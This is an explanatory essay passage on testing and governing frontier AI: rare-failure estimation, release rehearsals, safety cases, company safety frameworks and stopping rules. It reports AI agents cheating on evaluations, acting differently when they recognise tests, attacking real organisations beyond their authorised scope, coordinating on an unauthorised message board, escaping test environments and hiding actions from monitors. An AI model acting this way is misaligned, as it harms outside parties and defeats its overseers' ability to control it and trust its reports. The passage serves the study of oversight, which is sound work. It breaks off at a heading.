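In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing a model with one answer per request can make it look safer than it is. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

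Angell and colleagues developed a method that can estimate rates of harmful answers as low as one in 10,000 from 500 samples, instead of thousands. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the copy produces harmful answers 1,000 times as often as the original. If 50 of its 500 answers are harmful, each of the 50 counts as 0.001, so the estimate for the original is (50 × 0.001) / 500, or one in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by a factor of a hundred or more.

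Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimated the frequency of rare behaviour in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a very long answer, a tenth of prompts like those produce one twice as long, and a tenth of prompts like the latest ones produce one twice as long again, then about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, of all prompts produce an answer of that last length. The researchers can estimate this without having to find such prompts by chance. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models wrote excessively long answers. But an algorithm generates the prompts, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates for real users.

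*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to find realistic examples of rare behaviour efficiently, found that none of the earlier training methods it compared beat a simple baseline. The baseline generates answers until some show the behaviour, then trains the model on those answers, so it works only if the behaviour turns up at least a few times first.

All of this work requires someone to specify which behaviour to look for. The methods can usefully extend a test to failures too rare to see, but they do not search for failures that nobody has named.

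### Rehearsing a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find unnamed failures by simulating a model's release. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last reply, and had the new model write one. An auditor then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders counted instances of 20 known kinds. After OpenAI released each model, the researchers could compare their forecast with how the model behaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

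OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the rehearsal correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories that both methods covered, the rehearsal was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the rehearsal was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

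The method's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 messages, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method could discover this unlisted failure in an earlier model, yet it badly underestimated how often the later one would do it. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the rehearsal and the real service, which they think engineers can fix. They also admit that errors this large limit how far anyone should rely on the forecasts.

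OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a rehearsal with one million. A new model may also never use its new abilities when tested on old conversations. OpenAI therefore uses rehearsals alongside deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and still relies on the deliberate attempts for rare and severe risks.

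### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of rehearsing with real conversations is that a model has trouble telling the rehearsal from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from an ordinary user. It classified about 5 percent of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of rehearsed ones, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

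A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked at the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. It reasoned about how people were overseeing or judging it in 62 and 76 percent of samples from two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12 percent of samples from real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It describes a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which models took fewer covert actions because they reasoned that they were being evaluated. Some of the improvement after training models not to scheme may therefore have come from models recognising the test. In another experiment, training models on documents about how safety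 tests work raised their scores on those tests, although the models never mentioned being tested.

Awareness of being tested also seems to grow as developers train models to solve problems. One study that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites found that it increased greatly after training aimed only at capability. Another followed OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After its first stage of learning from text, the model almost never mentioned being tested. It mentioned this much more often after training on example answers, less often after training on people's preferences, and more often again after training that rewarded correct solutions.

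If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, extra trials will not correct the result. Suppose it would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises 99 percent of tests. It would then misbehave in about one test in 10,000 and have about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests cleanly. After a clean pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, less than a third of the true rate. Running a million trials would measure the rate in tests more precisely, but that rate would still be only a hundredth of the rate in real tasks.

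### When cheating decides the score

Tests of what a model *can* do have their own problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated before. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

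| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours of work would take a person more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, partly because it had too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

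When the measurement failed, METR sensibly turned to other test scores and the general trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But a developer who had promised to stop at a time horizon of, say, 40 hours could not have told from this test whether the model had reached it.

### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems when they broke into a real system at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the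 evaluation scored them.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, these evaluations went back to April.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident while measuring models' skill at cyberattacks. CyberScoop reports that staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems on 28 July. The institute ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had acted outside the limits of the test 19 times, across 10 runs. Seventeen of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the activity targeted real people, although the institute told Out-Law that it knew of no real-world harm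 (*UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*).

At least 44 of the 122 runs used neither of those models, and none of the 19 cases occurred in those runs. By the rule of three, 44 runs without a case are still compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

The causes were partly mundane. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models were capable of. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents in this position attacked real targets. IT Brief UK reports that, by the institute's account, an agent had kept pursuing its assigned goal and tried routes that its operators had not foreseen.

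A simulation lets testers watch for such behaviour without exposing anyone to it. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version with its filters off completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In these attacks, the models tampered with software that other people rely on, though nobody had asked them to.

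OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Both results could be correct, because the tasks and safeguards were different. Astra is also the more skilled attacker, so it may complete more of the attacks it starts. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to do better in the British test as well.

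### Whether the tests worked

Supporters of testing can take the summer's incidents as evidence that it works. The agents did things their operators had not predicted, and the operators learned about them before any catastrophe occurred. The British institute stopped its runs quickly and published its findings, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Without the tests, people might have discovered the same behaviour only after giving such agents much more important work.

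Hugging Face, though, had not agreed to be part of a test, and it announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic took about three months to disclose breaches that had begun in April. These tests exposed dangerous failures by letting them happen to people outside the laboratory. The failures were survivable because the systems could do only limited damage. MIRI's researchers make a similar claim, that developers can safely test only an AI too weak to kill everyone.

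The incidents don't fully establish that claim. Two available measures, blocking internet access by default and watching agents while they work, would probably have prevented much of what happened in the British case. The July attack on Hugging Face is more troubling because OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents. To find out whether a barrier will hold a more capable system, testers have to put the system behind it. If an escape could do irreversible harm, then before the test begins they need good evidence from another source that the barrier will hold.

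## Best practices, safety cases and rules for stopping

Airlines fly aircraft even though engineers cannot prove by testing alone that the flight computers are safe enough. Much of the remaining confidence comes from best practices, such as systematic hazard analysis and outside audits. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges argues that people should manage the dangers of AI in a similar way instead of banning it.

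Gyges calls AI "roughly a normal science", dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. On this view, campaigning for a ban is likely to backfire because it makes more useful measures harder to introduce, such as safety evaluations and release criteria, the conditions a system must meet before its developer releases it. Gyges accepts that AI has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls will work less well or at least very differently.

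Part of the case rests on how the technology has developed. Gyges says people can now convey to a computer what they mean and want, which nobody could do ten years ago. Modern systems also use so much electricity and computing power that none could improve itself out of control in somebody's basement. Perhaps five companies do frontier research, so there are five places to worry about instead of thousands. Gyges thinks the point about energy is the shakiest, because more efficient algorithms or computers could overturn it.

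The essay is aimed at people who think advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can accept nearly all of its argument and still want to halt AI research. Calling AI a normal science also doesn't settle what to do about a particular system. Release criteria protect people only if developers know what to look for and hold back any system that doesn't meet the criteria.

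### Starting from the losses

Developers have mostly looked for dangers informally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of finding hazards. He tried out a method that engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways, called systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. It has four stages:

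1. Name the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives orders to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For every order, ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
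4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe orders, or stop a correct order from taking effect.

An analyst can find four dangers in the order to open a train's doors without first imagining an accident. Passengers could die if nobody gives the order during a fire, if the driver gives it between stations, if it comes just before the train stops, or if the doors close again while someone is getting off.

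The last stage covers the causes. For example, a train might slide along an icy track with its wheels locked. A sensor would detect that the wheels had stopped, and the computer would follow its rule that the doors may open when the wheels stop. The doors would then open on a moving train, even though every part had worked as its designers intended.

Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that helps a company's researchers and can read the company's confidential code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the aim is to prevent theft of the code. One order he examined was the security team's order to shut the agent down, which might come too late because managers wanted to finish an important project and the security staff lacked the authority to overrule them. He also considered that the agent might persuade the person checking its work to approve something suspicious. An engineer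 who looked only for broken components would miss both problems.

He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The evidence is thin, since he followed up only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe orders. He also compared his results with a published sketch that was not meant to be complete. Nobody measured how many of the same causes a good brainstorming session would have found. He cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to the published account, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

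STPA makes the search for failures more manageable, because a system with 30 kinds of order raises 120 questions, no matter how many accidents could follow from them. But the analyst can ask only about orders and connections in the diagram. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and a diagram of the intended system would have shown no connection between them. Mylius had listed unauthorised communication channels as a hazard ten months earlier, but he started his analysis from that list, so STPA did not find the hazard for him.

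### What companies have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks that describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, revised 2026) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI came next with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The last column of the table gives the score a company would get if it copied the best promise any company had made on each criterion.

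| Area | Median company | Best company | All the best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The companies did especially badly on looking for risks that nobody has identified. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. Most of the frameworks are largely lists of two to four named dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In an early version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a team effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such promise in the later version.

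These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to search for unlisted misbehaviour, but its researchers have since developed a way to rehearse a release that can reveal it. By contrast, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Scoring also involved judgement, and the raters' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework that came third.

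The ratings are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't tell from these documents how safe AI is, but not that AI is dangerous. No company specified both the severity and the probability of harm at which it would refuse to accept the risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

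Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous but don't specify how likely the harm is or how much risk may remain.

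Some companies also compare the risk from their own model with the risk that already exists, including from competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could let the danger build up without anyone noticing. If each new model were allowed to be up to 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases could be about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

Why a practice is missing matters to the argument about halting AI. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that companies could solve with existing knowledge from problems that need new methods or better evidence. For example, companies have ways to consider how people might misuse a system but often fail to use them. By contrast, existing techniques work poorly for unknown risks and complicated interactions, and researchers don't agree on how to judge safeguards that have hardly any record of real use. Databases of past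 incidents help only a little, because they depend on voluntary reports and cannot contain events that have never happened.

A government could require companies to adopt existing best practices. But if an essential practice doesn't exist yet, anyone who defends relying on best practices has to explain why developers should continue their work in the meantime.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to tidy up its billing software overnight, on a computer that also holds customers' records. The company claims that the agent cannot send those records to anyone outside the company.

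The company argues that records could leave the computer in only two ways, through a network connection or through the folder where the agent puts its finished work. The computer has no direct connection to the internet, and an employee checks everything in the folder. As evidence, the company has a technician's inspection, a report from testers who tried and failed to get data out, and trials in which the employee caught every record that testers had hidden in the folder.

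Then someone notices that the computer collects software updates each night from another machine, which is connected to the internet. The technician's report was accurate, and the employee did catch every hidden record, but this is a third way out, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. Nobody has shown that the agent would use it. Even so, the company should keep the agent switched off until it has closed that route or shown that records can't leave through it.

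Writing down the argument made the mistake easier to find. Someone who saw only the successful tests would have had little reason to ask about software updates. This kind of weakness also occurs in practice. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable from its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

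The company in the example relies on outside controls, so its safety case would hold even if the agent tried to steal the records. Other safety cases argue that a model can't cause the harm or is unlikely to try. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the second requires evidence about the model's goals, which is hard to get.

### A halt inside the practice

If a company needs a valid safety case to proceed, it must stop when the case fails. People who recommend safety cases instead of a halt therefore accept a version of step 4, the claim that work must not continue unless someone has secured its safety. They apply it to one system and one use at a time, and they require acceptable safety rather than proof that nothing can go wrong.

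How much work this would stop depends on when developers have to make their safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. Applied strictly to the most advanced systems, this rule might stop the same training runs as a moratorium. Mylius reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence. Greenblatt's reasons are that adequate security is hard to achieve and that models might scheme against their developers.

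So far, researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this by drawing on the practice of older industries, beginning with British nuclear power, which formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers there start the safety case alongside the design and revise it until the system is retired. An airliner, for example, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its test flights.

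The equivalent decisions for a language model include whether to train it on texts about biological weapons and whether to adopt a design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning. An incident in July 2026 supports this criticism. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a safety case that covered only public release would have come too late.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision already made. Greenblatt worries that safety cases encourage bad thinking, and he would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. His worry is reasonable, since a team told to show that a system is safe has little incentive to look for the update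 machine. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the beginning.

Feakins and colleagues' own illustration shows how difficult this is for frontier AI. It supports the claim that a system will not lead to a catastrophe by addressing two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They intend it only as a basic example, but in a full safety case the developer would also need a reason to think that no other hazard could cause a catastrophe, which is the same problem that lists have.

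They also acknowledge a problem with the way engineers often measure risk, which is to combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest using a British principle that developers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. But the risk might still be far too high when the developer runs out of practicable safeguards. The British nuclear industry also has an upper limit on acceptable risk, but nobody has agreed on one for frontier AI.

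### Promises to stop

Developers can also adopt a stopping rule, a commitment made in advance to halt particular work if a stated condition occurs. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of all three companies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Usually, once a model reaches a certain level of capability, work must stop unless its safeguards meet a matching standard.

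A rule to stop when a set condition is met lets a company continue while its models are weak, without having to predict when they will become dangerous. It also makes the company decide what would be too dangerous before it has a valuable product to protect. But someone has to be able to tell when the condition has been met, and a test like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol cannot always show this.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their promises to stop, and the highest score was 50 percent, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest level of danger (Critical), but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta might not have to stop if a competitor's model was equally dangerous. xAI said only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily.

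Anthropic had made the best-known promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate protections. The May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues rated, committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. But in that version Anthropic also said that if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be ..." and it might lower its own requirements.

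In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its framework without the promise to pause on its own. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. An explanation lets outsiders judge whether the company has learned something or has found its promise inconvenient, but it doesn't restore the protection that people expected from the promise.

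### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks and that it wanted time to meet its own standards.

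The halt was limited. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. So did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused significant costs and delays. The company had promised to halt development at the Critical level, but it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be there, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI was following that rule or making a new decision.

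OpenAI also introduced a much more specific stopping rule. Help Net Security reports that the company monitors its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. If an alert suggests that a model has probably broken out of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is doing something dangerous.

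The questions from STPA help show where this rule might fail. Staff might not pause the work if managers press them to continue, or they might pause harmless work so often that everyone resents the alarms. They might also act too late. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. Staff might also restart the work before finding the cause.

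Longer pauses can also end too early. About a month after OpenAI announced the August pause and its new protections, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, then tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

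One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that programmers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem, but nobody had released a new version. A list of known security flaws would not have included it. OpenAI found the flaw because it had stopped and searched its own systems for weaknesses.

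METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, announced on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

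OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work and use the time to make its systems safer. They are weaker evidence that a company will keep a promise to stop when it would rather continue, because OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when its defences were good enough to resume.

### Who can make a company stop

Some companies have created bodies that can overrule or question their managers. OpenAI's board can reverse a safety decision, and Anthropic sends its safety reports to an outside trust. Most of the frameworks have nothing comparable. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on oversight by a board's risk committee. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

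Governments have begun to give these documents some legal force. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own. It is still unclear what would count as violating a framework.

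In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit these laws. It covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. The laws therefore apply, to a limited extent, inside the laboratory, where the incidents of 2026 began.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company could be fined for training past a threshold at which it had promised to stop, but would face very little risk if it had only promised to "consider" stopping. Even for a clear violation, a $1 million fine is small compared with what a company might lose by delaying a frontier model.

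### Whether a rule its author can rewrite is enough

A reliable stopping rule would be a strong reply to the argument for a halt. Developers wouldn't need to foresee every failure, because they would stop whenever they no longer had evidence that continuing was safe. The reply is weaker if a company can change the rule when it would have to stop. A company may keep its promise for years simply because its models are nowhere near the threshold, so that record is little evidence of what it will do when a model worth billions of dollars crosses the threshold and competitors are close behind.

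xAI's framework shows the problem. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and in July the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's limits. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI may have had a good reason, but outsiders have no way to know.

Forbidding all changes to the rules would cause other problems. People set the first thresholds before they knew how the systems would develop, so some are bound to be wrong. OpenAI plans to update its Preparedness Framework as its models improve, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*, and it shouldn't keep rules that no longer fit. One compromise would be to let a company tighten its rules immediately but require notice and an outside body's consent before it loosens them.

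Gyges also doubts that society can make good collective decisions about AI, but calls this a human problem rather than a fault in the technology. That distinction does little to help the case for best practices, because a safeguard doesn't protect anyone if people abandon it under pressure. Step 3 is about whether the available methods secure safety well enough, which depends partly on whether developers will use them.

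But companies' weak promises do not by themselves justify a moratorium. If the problem is that companies can rewrite their own rules, governments could take away that power and let work continue wherever developers meet the standard. A moratorium would need enforcement too, so its supporters can't reject this alternative merely because companies would resist it. Their better argument is that a simple ban may be easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company has exceeded a fixed limit on computing power much more easily than whether a 200-page safety case is sound, especially when the company knows far more about the system.

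## When the lack of proven safety is a reason to stop

An inspector who rejects a company's safety case knows only that nobody has shown the system to be safe. Under step 4 of the argument, that is enough to require a halt. Applied generally, this rule would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove that a new medicine or bridge will never kill anyone. Supporters of a halt therefore need a reason to treat AI more strictly. They might appeal to precaution, because the harm would be irreversible. They might also argue that the expected losses outweigh the gains, or that developers have no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

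### Precaution

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, argues from precaution in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He points out that nobody knows how to make an AI that is smarter than people behave as its makers intend. Because the possible harm includes extinction, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. If humanity could act as one, he writes, it could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial chance of producing an uncontrolled system. Since it can't, he recommends a large investment in safety research, along with regulation and treaties.

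Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence seems, because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. Bengio adds that the losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable.

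In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more serious difficulty, which is that a rule against any course that might do grave harm often forbids every option, including doing nothing. Halting AI research might delay medicines that would have saved millions of people, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid the halt as well as the research. Sunstein thought the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

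The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when people cannot give reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept.

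A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might think that AI meets all these conditions. Someone with a fatal illness would disagree about the gains, because the minimum a halt secures for them is an early death. The halt also has to secure its minimum for everyone else. If some developers ignored it and built a superintelligence anyway, the worst outcome of halting would also be extinction, and Gardiner's rule would give no reason to prefer a halt.

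In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that safety measures can only make a catastrophe less likely, and that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in them, however small. He concludes that frontier AI development must pause worldwide. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough".

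Leike was right about the rule, since a halt can't guarantee safety either. But Hunt doesn't need to demand certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work he relies on, told him that research might raise the chance of a controllable superintelligence from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Anyone who accepts even Yampolskiy's figures has ample reason to stop.

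### Weighing gains against losses

Someone who decides by expected value doesn't treat unproven safety as a special category. Let *p* be the probability that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *V* the value of success, and *W* the worth of a world that never builds it. If a catastrophe counts as zero, building has the higher expected value when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *W*.

So any risk below 1 − *W*/*V* is acceptable. This limit is close to zero if success would be only slightly better than a world without superintelligence, and high if success would be far better.

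In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread concern about AI, thinks building superintelligence would be far better for people alive today than forgoing it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines that game stays alive. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

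His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. Building superintelligence raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

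The 97 percent figure assumes that people want to maximise their average lifespan regardless of the danger, and few do. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. When he allows for this caution, launching immediately is the best choice in fewer cases. He also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full judgement would have to consider important factors that the paper omits.

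The economist Chad Jones asked a related question in 2024. By Bostrom's account, he considered when a planner should switch off an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that life today is worth 6 units a year and that every tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units. A tenfold rise would then justify a risk of extinction of up to 28 percent (2.3 / 8.3), and a thousandfold rise up to 53 percent. Suppose instead that the benefit of extra income levels off and never exceeds 1 unit. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of at most 14 percent (1 / 7).

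Jones also found that the planner should accept far more risk if AI reduces deaths. Longer life is much closer to what extinction would take away, and extra years don't lose value the way extra cars do. So Jones and Bostrom agree that the case for taking the risk depends more on medical gains than on economic ones. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly defeat ageing should expect much less from taking the risk than Bostrom does.

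### Whether anyone may impose the risk

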